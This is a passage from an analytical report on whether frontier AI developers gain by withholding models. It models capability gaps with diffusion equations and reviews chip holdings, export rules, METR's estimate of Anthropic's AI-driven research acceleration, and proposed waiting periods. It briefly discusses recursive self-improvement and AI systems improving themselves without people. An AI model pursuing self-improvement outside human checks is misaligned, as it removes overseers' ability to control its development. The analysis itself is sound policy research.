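Most of the saving on the final run probably came from hardware, since Meta's chips could be up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's. The Chinchilla scaling laws would have cut the cost of an equivalent model by another factor of three. A threefold improvement in methods over two years is much slower progress than MIRI estimates for 2023 to 2025. One possible reason is that followers in 2022 made little use of distillation, though MIRI's estimate also includes improvements in later stages of training that barely existed then.

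Cottier concluded that the cost of computing power slowed imitators most, followed by a shortage of experienced engineers. Money could partly replace skill. With about $2 million for computing, only the best three to seven labs had the talent to replicate GPT-3. With $10 million, about four people with two years of relevant experience between them could have managed it, because they could afford more mistakes.

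Publicity about what GPT-3 could do helped imitators most, followed by sponsors who donated computing power and then by free software for training large models. OpenAI also published GPT-3's training settings, which Cottier thinks saved an imitator about 8% of its computing costs. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, copied those settings but ran out of resources before it could match GPT-3.

Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers. According to Cottier, they didn't realize how useful a very large language model would be until GPT-3 came out, and then they built their own. He estimates that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor the scaling research behind it, another developer would have made an equivalent discovery in about six months, with a range of one to 18 months. Withholding both might have extended OpenAI's lead over rivals with plenty of computing power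 by about half a year. Rivals with less computing power needed far longer, even with the methods published.

### Who has the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power that five American labs were using at the end of 2025. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same capacity. They include rented computing power, which is nearly all of what OpenAI and Anthropic use.

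| Lab | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI's total had grown about 17-fold in two years, and the company planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) puts OpenAI's signed contracts at $730 billion and Anthropic's at $672 billion, including optional amounts that may never be spent. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports a figure from Anthropic's updated prospectus that is counted differently, $895 billion in commitments through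 2045.

Epoch AI has not yet published equivalent figures for Chinese labs, but its work on smuggling gives a rough total for the country. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, or about a third of the country's computing power. That implies a national total of about 2 million, not much more than OpenAI alone had, shared among many companies. According to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, Justin Lin of Alibaba's Qwen team told the January summit in Beijing that American labs had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as their Chinese competitors.

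These figures suggest that the value of secrets depends on the rival's computing power. OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much computing power as Anthropic. If it also had four months' worth of methods that Anthropic lacked, those methods would multiply its effective computing power by 1.4 at the threefold rate and 1.8 at the sixfold rate. Secrets would therefore matter about as much as chips between those two companies. Against a follower with a tenth of the computing power, the same secrets would add little to a tenfold advantage.

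### The November export rules

Chinese companies have got around American limits on chip exports by renting computing power abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia. Hutong Research, an advisory firm, estimates that overseas data centres supply about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms (*Jensen Huang is back*, The Straits Times). On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced that data centres outside the United States would need a licence to provide Chinese clients with significant computing power. Tencent told investors that a future generation of its model could take longer to develop.

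By the same arithmetic, a company that loses 30% of its computing power would need roughly four months to make up the difference through better methods if those methods improve threefold a year, and a month and a half if they improve 16-fold. The delay for flagship models could be longer. According to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, Chinese labs have relied on Nvidia hardware for the most intensive stage of training and often did that work abroad. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the gap could reach nine months.

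DeepSeek is training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips, according to people familiar with the matter. If V5 performs well, chip limits will look like a weaker barrier than they do now. However, China's leading developers still use mainly Nvidia chips, according to Blablová and Rahman in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

If Chinese models fall further behind over the next year, outsiders will struggle to tell whether chips or methods matter more, because American companies are making distillation harder while US chip restrictions are in force. Chinese labs could be held back by a lack of chips or by a lack of Claude's answers to train on. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai quoted in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, called the combination a "total lockdown" in the short term.

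### Cheap to match, expensive to lead

People who think leads rest on computing power argue that followers can afford to match older models but not the newest ones. By the time a $100 million model costs $6 million to match, the leader has moved on to a run that costs several hundred million, and the follower has to wait for that price to fall too. The lag could even grow. If costs fall 16-fold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leaders' computing power waits 10 months to match their models. If the leaders tripled their computing power while the follower's stayed the same, the wait would lengthen to 15 months.

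Another argument for this view is that developing new methods takes chips. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by University of Chicago researchers, who found that the most important past advances took large amounts of computing power to develop and test. If so, the leaders' advantage in methods comes partly from their advantage in chips.

The main evidence on the other side is that some developers with few chips build strong models. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained V3.2-Exp with 3.8 × 10^24 operations, about one twenty-sixth of California's threshold for a frontier model. In September 2025 it was among the highest-scoring models whose training compute outsiders could estimate. Seven and a half months after Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B, its smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed that model with roughly a tenth of the training compute. USCC adds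 that open models improve through wide use, and reports that other developers have built more than 100,000 models from Qwen.

American labs with plenty of chips have also done worse than their computing power would predict. Meta's superintelligence lab had nearly as many chips as Anthropic at the end of 2025, but no Meta model has held the top ECI score for two months or more. The test version of xAI's Grok 4.3 scored about the same as Kimi K2.6, although Moonshot almost certainly had far fewer chips. Both results are hard to explain if computing power alone determines how good a lab's models are.

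Still, the efficient Chinese models matched capabilities that others had already shown. The three companies that held the top score for any length of time, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, also had the most computing power. The record so far fits the view that a developer needs a lot of chips to lead, but that having them doesn't guarantee a lead. Followers with good methods can stay within months of the leader without ever overtaking it.

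It is harder to tell how much followers' efficiency depends on the leaders' outputs, which matters to a developer considering withholding a model. MIRI deliberately counted distilled models because followers can use existing models to train new ones. Epoch AI and Google DeepMind left them out of their main estimate but got similar results in an appendix that included them. This suggests that distillation matters less than the leaders claim, but the evidence is weak because developers seldom disclose whether they used distillation, and the main estimate probably included some distilled models too.

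### What this means for withholding

If the lead rests on chips, a developer should generally sell its model, because revenue pays for more of them. Anthropic has particular reason to sell. AIStockWire counts $442 billion of its contracts as non-cancelable, so it owes most of that money whether or not it has a new model to sell. Withholding a model frees some chips for research, but probably not many if customers keep using the previous one. OpenAI divided its computing power about equally between research and customers in 2025. If withholding a model let it move a tenth of the customers' share to research, its research capacity would rise by 10%, equivalent to about one month of progress at the threefold rate.

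Withholding a model may lengthen even a lead that rests on computing power, because it stops followers from distilling the model. Suppose, as an invented example, that the computing power needed to match a given model falls 16-fold a year for followers who can query the leaders' models and sixfold for those who cannot. A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would then need 15 months to catch up instead of 10. Withholding would add those five months only if nobody else sold an equally good model.

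If the lead rests on methods, protecting what the staff know matters more than protecting the model. A rival with as many chips may need only to hear that something works, so keeping a new capability secret protects the lead better than announcing it and restricting access. An announcement gives away much less to a follower short of chips, and restricting access matters more in that case.

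## Whether automated research outruns the spread of ideas

Exclusive use of a withheld model preserves a developer's lead only if the extra progress it brings outpaces the spread of the developer's ideas to rivals. That depends on how fast the leader works with its best model, how fast rivals work with theirs, and how quickly the leader's advances reach them. Only the leader's speed has a published measurement, which comes from one company and is very uncertain.

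### A model of the gap

The simple equation for diffusion is easier to compare with this evidence if it counts capability in months of ordinary progress, meaning what a developer would achieve in a month without AI help:

dG/dt = (a − b) − kG

G is the capability gap, and dG/dt is how much it changes each month. The leader's and follower's research speed-ups are a and b, so a leader with a = 3 makes three months of ordinary progress every month. The share of the gap that leaks away each month is k, which the earlier equation called δ. The model is illustrative and leaves out nearly all other factors.

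By the same reasoning as before, the gap settles at G = (a − b)/k, and the time lead is G/a. The table uses invented values.

| Case | a | b | k | Gap, in months of ordinary progress | Time lead, in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small speed-ups | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Large speed-ups | 5 | 2 | 0.25 | 12 | 2.4 |
| Small speed-ups, with secrecy | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.10 | 3 | 2 |
| Large speed-ups, with secrecy | 5 | 2 | 0.10 | 30 | 6 |

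Going from small to large speed-ups makes the gap ten times as large but only triples the time lead. The time lead equals (1 − b/a)/k, so the earlier ceiling of 1/k still applies, which is four months at the higher rate of leakage (k = 0.25) and ten months at the lower one (k = 0.10). Moving from the higher rate to the lower multiplies both the gap and the time lead by two and a half.

A low k also slows the gap's growth. The gap covers half the distance to its final value in 0.69/k months, which is about three months when k is 0.25 and seven when k is 0.10. In the last row of the table, a leader that started level with its rival would have to keep its secrets for seven months to build a gap of 15.

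### When the gap stops settling

So far a has been constant. But the leader works faster partly because it has a better model than the follower, so a should rise as the gap widens:

a = a₀ + cG

Here a₀ is the speed-up the leader would have with a model no better than the follower's, and c is the extra speed it gets from each month of gap. Putting this into the first equation gives

dG/dt = (a₀ − b) − (k − c)G

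The benefit of a better model, c, now widens the gap, while leakage, k, narrows it. If c is smaller than k, the gap settles at (a₀ − b)/(k − c). Otherwise it keeps growing. In the table, the companies start level, with a₀ = 1.5, b = 1.2 and k = 0.25.

| c | What happens to the gap | Time lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Settles at 1.2 | 0.8 months |
| 0.10 | Settles at 2 | 1.2 months |
| 0.20 | Settles at 6 | 2.2 months |
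| 0.25 | Grows by 0.3 every month | Rises towards 4 months |
| 0.30 | Reaches 5 after one year, 14 after two and 30 after three | Stays below 4 months |

Secrecy matters most near the threshold. If c were 0.15, the gap would level off with k at 0.25 but grow forever with k at 0.10. A developer could then turn a limited lead into a growing one just by leaking less.

### How much faster Anthropic works

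The best evidence on acceleration comes from METR's review of Anthropic's internal data, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's staff had access to data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with employees. They found a twofold acceleration in October 2026 compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but said they would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

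METR relied partly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the speedup to AI, but is very unsure of that share.

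These figures put a at roughly 1.7 from AI help alone. Progress is now 1.9 times its old pace, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, or about 0.7. Applying the same share to METR's wider range gives values of a from 1.2 to 2.6.

Estimates of the acceleration have risen as newer models entered the data. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* lists at least 1.5 in September, from Anthropic's technical document for Opus 5.5, then about 1.7 from the one for Haiku 5.5 and 1.9 from METR's report. METR's figure is higher than the Haiku 5.5 figure because it includes models that Anthropic has not released, three of which finished training between July and October. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted in the newsletter, points out that the acceleration is visible only if one counts the internal models. A rival that judges Anthropic by the models on sale would therefore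 underestimate its pace.

Few people expected a figure this high. Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026, and METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

The estimate could still be too high. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of METR's summary, lists several reasons. The index favours tasks whose results are easy to check, Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and causes other than AI probably contributed a lot in late 2025. But some growth rates have risen further recently, and the index has sometimes understated improvements in real use.

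Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, a newsletter post that predates METR's report, also suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up. Anthropic trailed on the ECI before Mythos, so part of the jump could be the closing of that gap. Todd's second explanation is that Anthropic used an unusually large amount of computing power for Mythos, which cost about five times as much as earlier models. METR's finding on training compute counts against this, although it covers a longer period. Todd also doubted that AI had made Anthropic's researchers three times as fast. METR's estimate is below three but supports the idea that AI was helping a good deal.

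Customers have not always noticed the improvement. The Tech Trenches writer, who uses coding agents every day, went back from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.5 because the newer model stopped following instructions. He thinks a company can double the rate at which its models improve on benchmarks while its product gets worse for users. This is one customer's experience, but it is a reason not to treat *a* as a measure of progress in everything a model does.

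### What Anthropic left out

Outsiders cannot check much of METR's work because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. METR says the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than it should.

Anthropic had already published its own risk report in August. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also read a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". This is a reason to give METR's estimate more weight than the company's public report.

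Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the deletions make the work harder to check. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. If he is right, some of Anthropic's methods for using AI in research are not yet common knowledge, and hiding them lowers k. But a company has reasons to withhold such details even if its rivals already know most of them.

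### Code, agents and surveys

Most figures that companies publish measure how much work AI does rather than how fast research advances. One example is the eightfold rise in code per engineer at Anthropic, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

Thomas Kwa of METR tried to convert the code figure into a gain in researchers' overall productivity. Assuming that each line of code was as good and as concise as before 2025, Kwa (2026) found that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive under every economic model he used. He presented this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree.

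Employees give much higher estimates. The fourfold gain Anthropic reported for an early Mythos model was the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams. By October, users of the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive, double the figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because employees gave them quickly in informal Slack polls. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, broad questions and framing, and noted that people find it hard to estimate such gains accurately.

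Even accurate answers would not measure a, because a researcher who works faster still has to wait for experiments. One simple way to allow for this is to assume that

a = uᵉ

where u is how many times more productive each researcher becomes and e is the weight of research labour in progress. Computing power, which supplies the remaining weight, stays on its usual path. If u is 12 and a is 1.7, then e is about 0.21, and doubling every researcher's productivity would speed up the company by only 16%. If employees overestimate and u is really 4, then e is about 0.38 and the same doubling would speed it up by 30%. Either way, most of the gain for individuals does not become faster progress for the company.

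Claude is already strong on tests with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But a person chose the test's goal and measure of success, neither of which is given in advance in a company's research.

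Anthropic has also tested Claude on choosing what to do in research. In one project, groups of Claude agents looked for ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week, while the agents closed 97% using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. However, the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

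In another test, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked Claude what it would have done next. Another copy of Claude preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time for Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. These percentages overstate Claude's judgement relative to people's because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the people had chosen badly, so the improvement between models is more informative than either percentage.

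Anthropic's index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, though Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. The index therefore rose more than 26-fold, while the estimates of *a* rose by much less than a factor of two. Research does not speed up in proportion to the share Claude leads, perhaps because Claude takes over the easier projects first or because people still have to check the results. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mostly assists them and seldom contributes on its own, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

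OpenAI's figures also show heavy use of AI but do not measure a. Liberty, citing the company's September announcement, reports that by mid-August its research staff used 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay. OpenAI also said that staff who run experiments were each running more of them than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. Liberty warns that the 3.1 ratio does not mean research is going 3.1 times as fast. The company's supply of chips also grew a great deal over the same period, which by itself would let each person run more experiments.

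### What exclusive use is worth today

There seem to be no published measurements of b or k, but the evidence on a allows rough guesses. If a follower can buy a model of the same class as Mythos 5, its staff become six times as productive with it, as Anthropic's staff said they did, and e is 0.21, then b is about 1.47, compared with 1.7 for a leader with the best internal model. The follower's researchers may get less from the model. Liberty argues that a company's advantage depends on the quality of the model and how well its staff can use it, so a slightly weaker model in a well-organised company may be worth more than a better one elsewhere.

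The time lead is at most 1/k, so a steady lag limits how large k can be. Open-weight models have trailed closed ones by four to six months, so k is at most 0.17 to 0.25 per month. If followers' own research runs at half the leader's speed, k is between 0.08 and 0.13 per month. These estimates include followers' gains from distillation, which withholding would reduce.

| Assumption about the follower | Time lead with k = 0.25 | Time lead with k = 0.10 |
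|---|---|---|
| It buys a model of the Mythos 5 class (b = 1.47) | About half a month | 1.4 months |
| It gets no help from AI (b = 1) | 1.6 months | 4.1 months |
| It has an equally good internal model (b = 1.7) | None | None |

The table shows only the part of the lead that comes from faster research, so a leader with more chips or better staff could be further ahead. By these figures, a developer with exclusive use of the best model currently gains perhaps a few weeks over a rival that buys the best released model. The last row may best match the contest between Anthropic and OpenAI, which both use unreleased models in-house.

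The same evidence gives a rough value for c. In the 12 months to October 2026, Anthropic made as much progress as would ordinarily take about 23 months, and the part of its speed-up due to AI rose by 0.7. If a rival with an equally good model would get the same help from it, c is 0.7 ÷ 23, or about 0.03 per month of gap. That is well below any plausible k, so the gap should settle at a stable size.

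But c probably rises as models improve. If each month of ordinary progress raises a by about 2.3%, c reaches 0.10 when a is about 4.3 and 0.25 when a is about 11. If Anthropic followed the same curve from October 2026, its c would pass 0.10 in early 2028 and 0.25 that summer.

These dates should not be taken as forecasts, because the curve rests on one year of data from one company and reaches infinity about four months after the second threshold, which no company with a limited number of chips could achieve. The curve does show that measurements from 2026 could fail to reveal a threshold only a year or two away, and that a developer would want to know c before deciding how tightly to guard its secrets. thezvi is more alarmed and says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement possibly less than a year away.

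### Limits from chips and experiments

In the first equation, only the quality of AI models limits how much research speeds up. In practice, research also needs chips for experiments. Anthropic says that writing code and running experiments now takes almost no human time but still requires computing power. As researchers speed up, a larger share of their waiting is for computing power.

METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It is not confident in that finding, because its view of several bottlenecks changed as it received more detailed information. Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders cannot tell how close any of them is. Eleven researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues raised computing power as a constraint, but they spoke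 in 2025, before most of the acceleration that METR measured.

AI could ease the shortage by helping a company make better use of the chips it has. OpenAI says its models helped design and test its Jalapeño chip. For some calculations on the chip, programs written by Codex with Astra ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts. This speedup increases effective computing power only for those calculations, and a rival that could copy the programs would gain as much.

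Anthropic says a shortage of chips or energy could make progress level off, but it considers a plateau unlikely because no measure of capability has shown one yet. According to Tom's Hardware, in Anthropic's most extreme scenario AI systems improve themselves without people, and the pace of progress depends almost entirely on the available computing power.

If chips set the pace of research, the ratio b/a would be close to the ratio of the two companies' computing power, which would determine the time lead. Anthropic had about 68% of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025. With everything else equal, OpenAI's lead over Anthropic would be 1.3 months at k = 0.25 and 3.2 months at k = 0.10. Its lead over a company with a tenth of its chips would be 3.6 months at k = 0.25 and 9 months at k = 0.10. Automated research would then widen every capability gap, but chip supply would determine the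 order of the companies.

Withholding a model would still matter in that scenario, because a follower that could buy it would have an automated researcher as good as the leader's. But the follower could run only as many copies and experiments as its chips allowed.

### The 14-day wait and the 60 to 90 days

A rule that delays the use of a new model in research, such as Anthropic's 14-day trial, directly lowers *a*. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait.

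Researchers keep using the previous model during the wait, so each rule leaves their tools a few weeks or months behind what they would otherwise have. At the present pace of improvement, the effect is small. If *a* has risen from 1 to 1.7 over a year, it has gained about 0.06 a month. A 14-day wait lowers it by 0.03, and a 60- to 90-day wait lowers it by 0.12 to 0.17, or 7% to 10% of 1.7.

The downside is greater if models are improving quickly. Suppose a is 5, b is 2, both have been doubling every six months, and k is 0.25. The table gives the gap and time lead that would result if the speed-ups then stayed constant.

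| Wait | Leader's a | Gap and time lead if only the leader waits | Gap and time lead if both wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 12 and 2.4 months | 12 and 2.4 months |
| 14 days | 4.7 | 11 and 2.3 months | 11.4 and 2.4 months |
| 60 days | 4.0 | 7.9 and 2.0 months | 9.6 and 2.4 months |
| 90 days | 3.6 | 6.2 and 1.8 months | 8.5 and 2.4 months |

A wait that applies to both companies narrows the capability gap but does not change the time lead, because it reduces a and b in the same proportion. A developer that waits alone loses on both measures, so Amodei has a competitive reason, as well as a safety one, to want a law that binds everyone. A rival outside the law's reach would gain in the same way as one that chose not to wait.

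In the table, Anthropic's 14 days slow the leader by about 5%. Häggström reached a similar figure with an analogy. He had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing a car near the edge of the Grand Canyon from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour, and after reading about the 14 days he changed the 50 to 85, a reduction of about 6%.

Amodei wants to prevent a sudden runaway rather than slow progress by a fixed percentage. A waiting period sets a minimum time between one model and a successor that it helped to build. If models could otherwise design and train their successors within days, a 14-day wait would still allow about 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait about six, and a 90-day wait about four. The difference between 14 and 90 days, which is small today, would then be large. Three of Anthropic's internal models finished training between July and October 2026, so a 90-day wait would already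 have kept the company using models one or two generations behind its newest.

A waiting period could also encourage withholding. As Patel describes it, the proposal limits what a developer may do with a model it has just trained, but it is unclear whether it would also limit a rival that bought the model. If it did not, a developer that sold its model at once would let rivals use it for research before its own staff could, and b might exceed a for two or three months. The developer's safest course would be to keep the model off the market until its own wait ended.

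Patel would require 90 days of public release first, which would remove that option. Rivals could then use the leader's model in their research at least as early as the leader could, so the leader would lose most of the advantage of exclusive use unless the released model refused such work. Patel's main argument is about safety. He says a company that doesn't trust a model with the public has even less reason to trust it to build the next one, because that job is more dangerous.

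Tech Trenches doubts that anyone can enforce the 14-day wait. Anthropic's own staff decide which work falls under the exemption for alignment, security and safety research. Amodei suggests that an independent evaluator could judge such cases, but Anthropic has not promised that anyone will check compliance with the wait or publish a record of which jobs used the new model. If half of Anthropic's capabilities research continued under the exemption, the wait would lower a by about half as much as the table shows.
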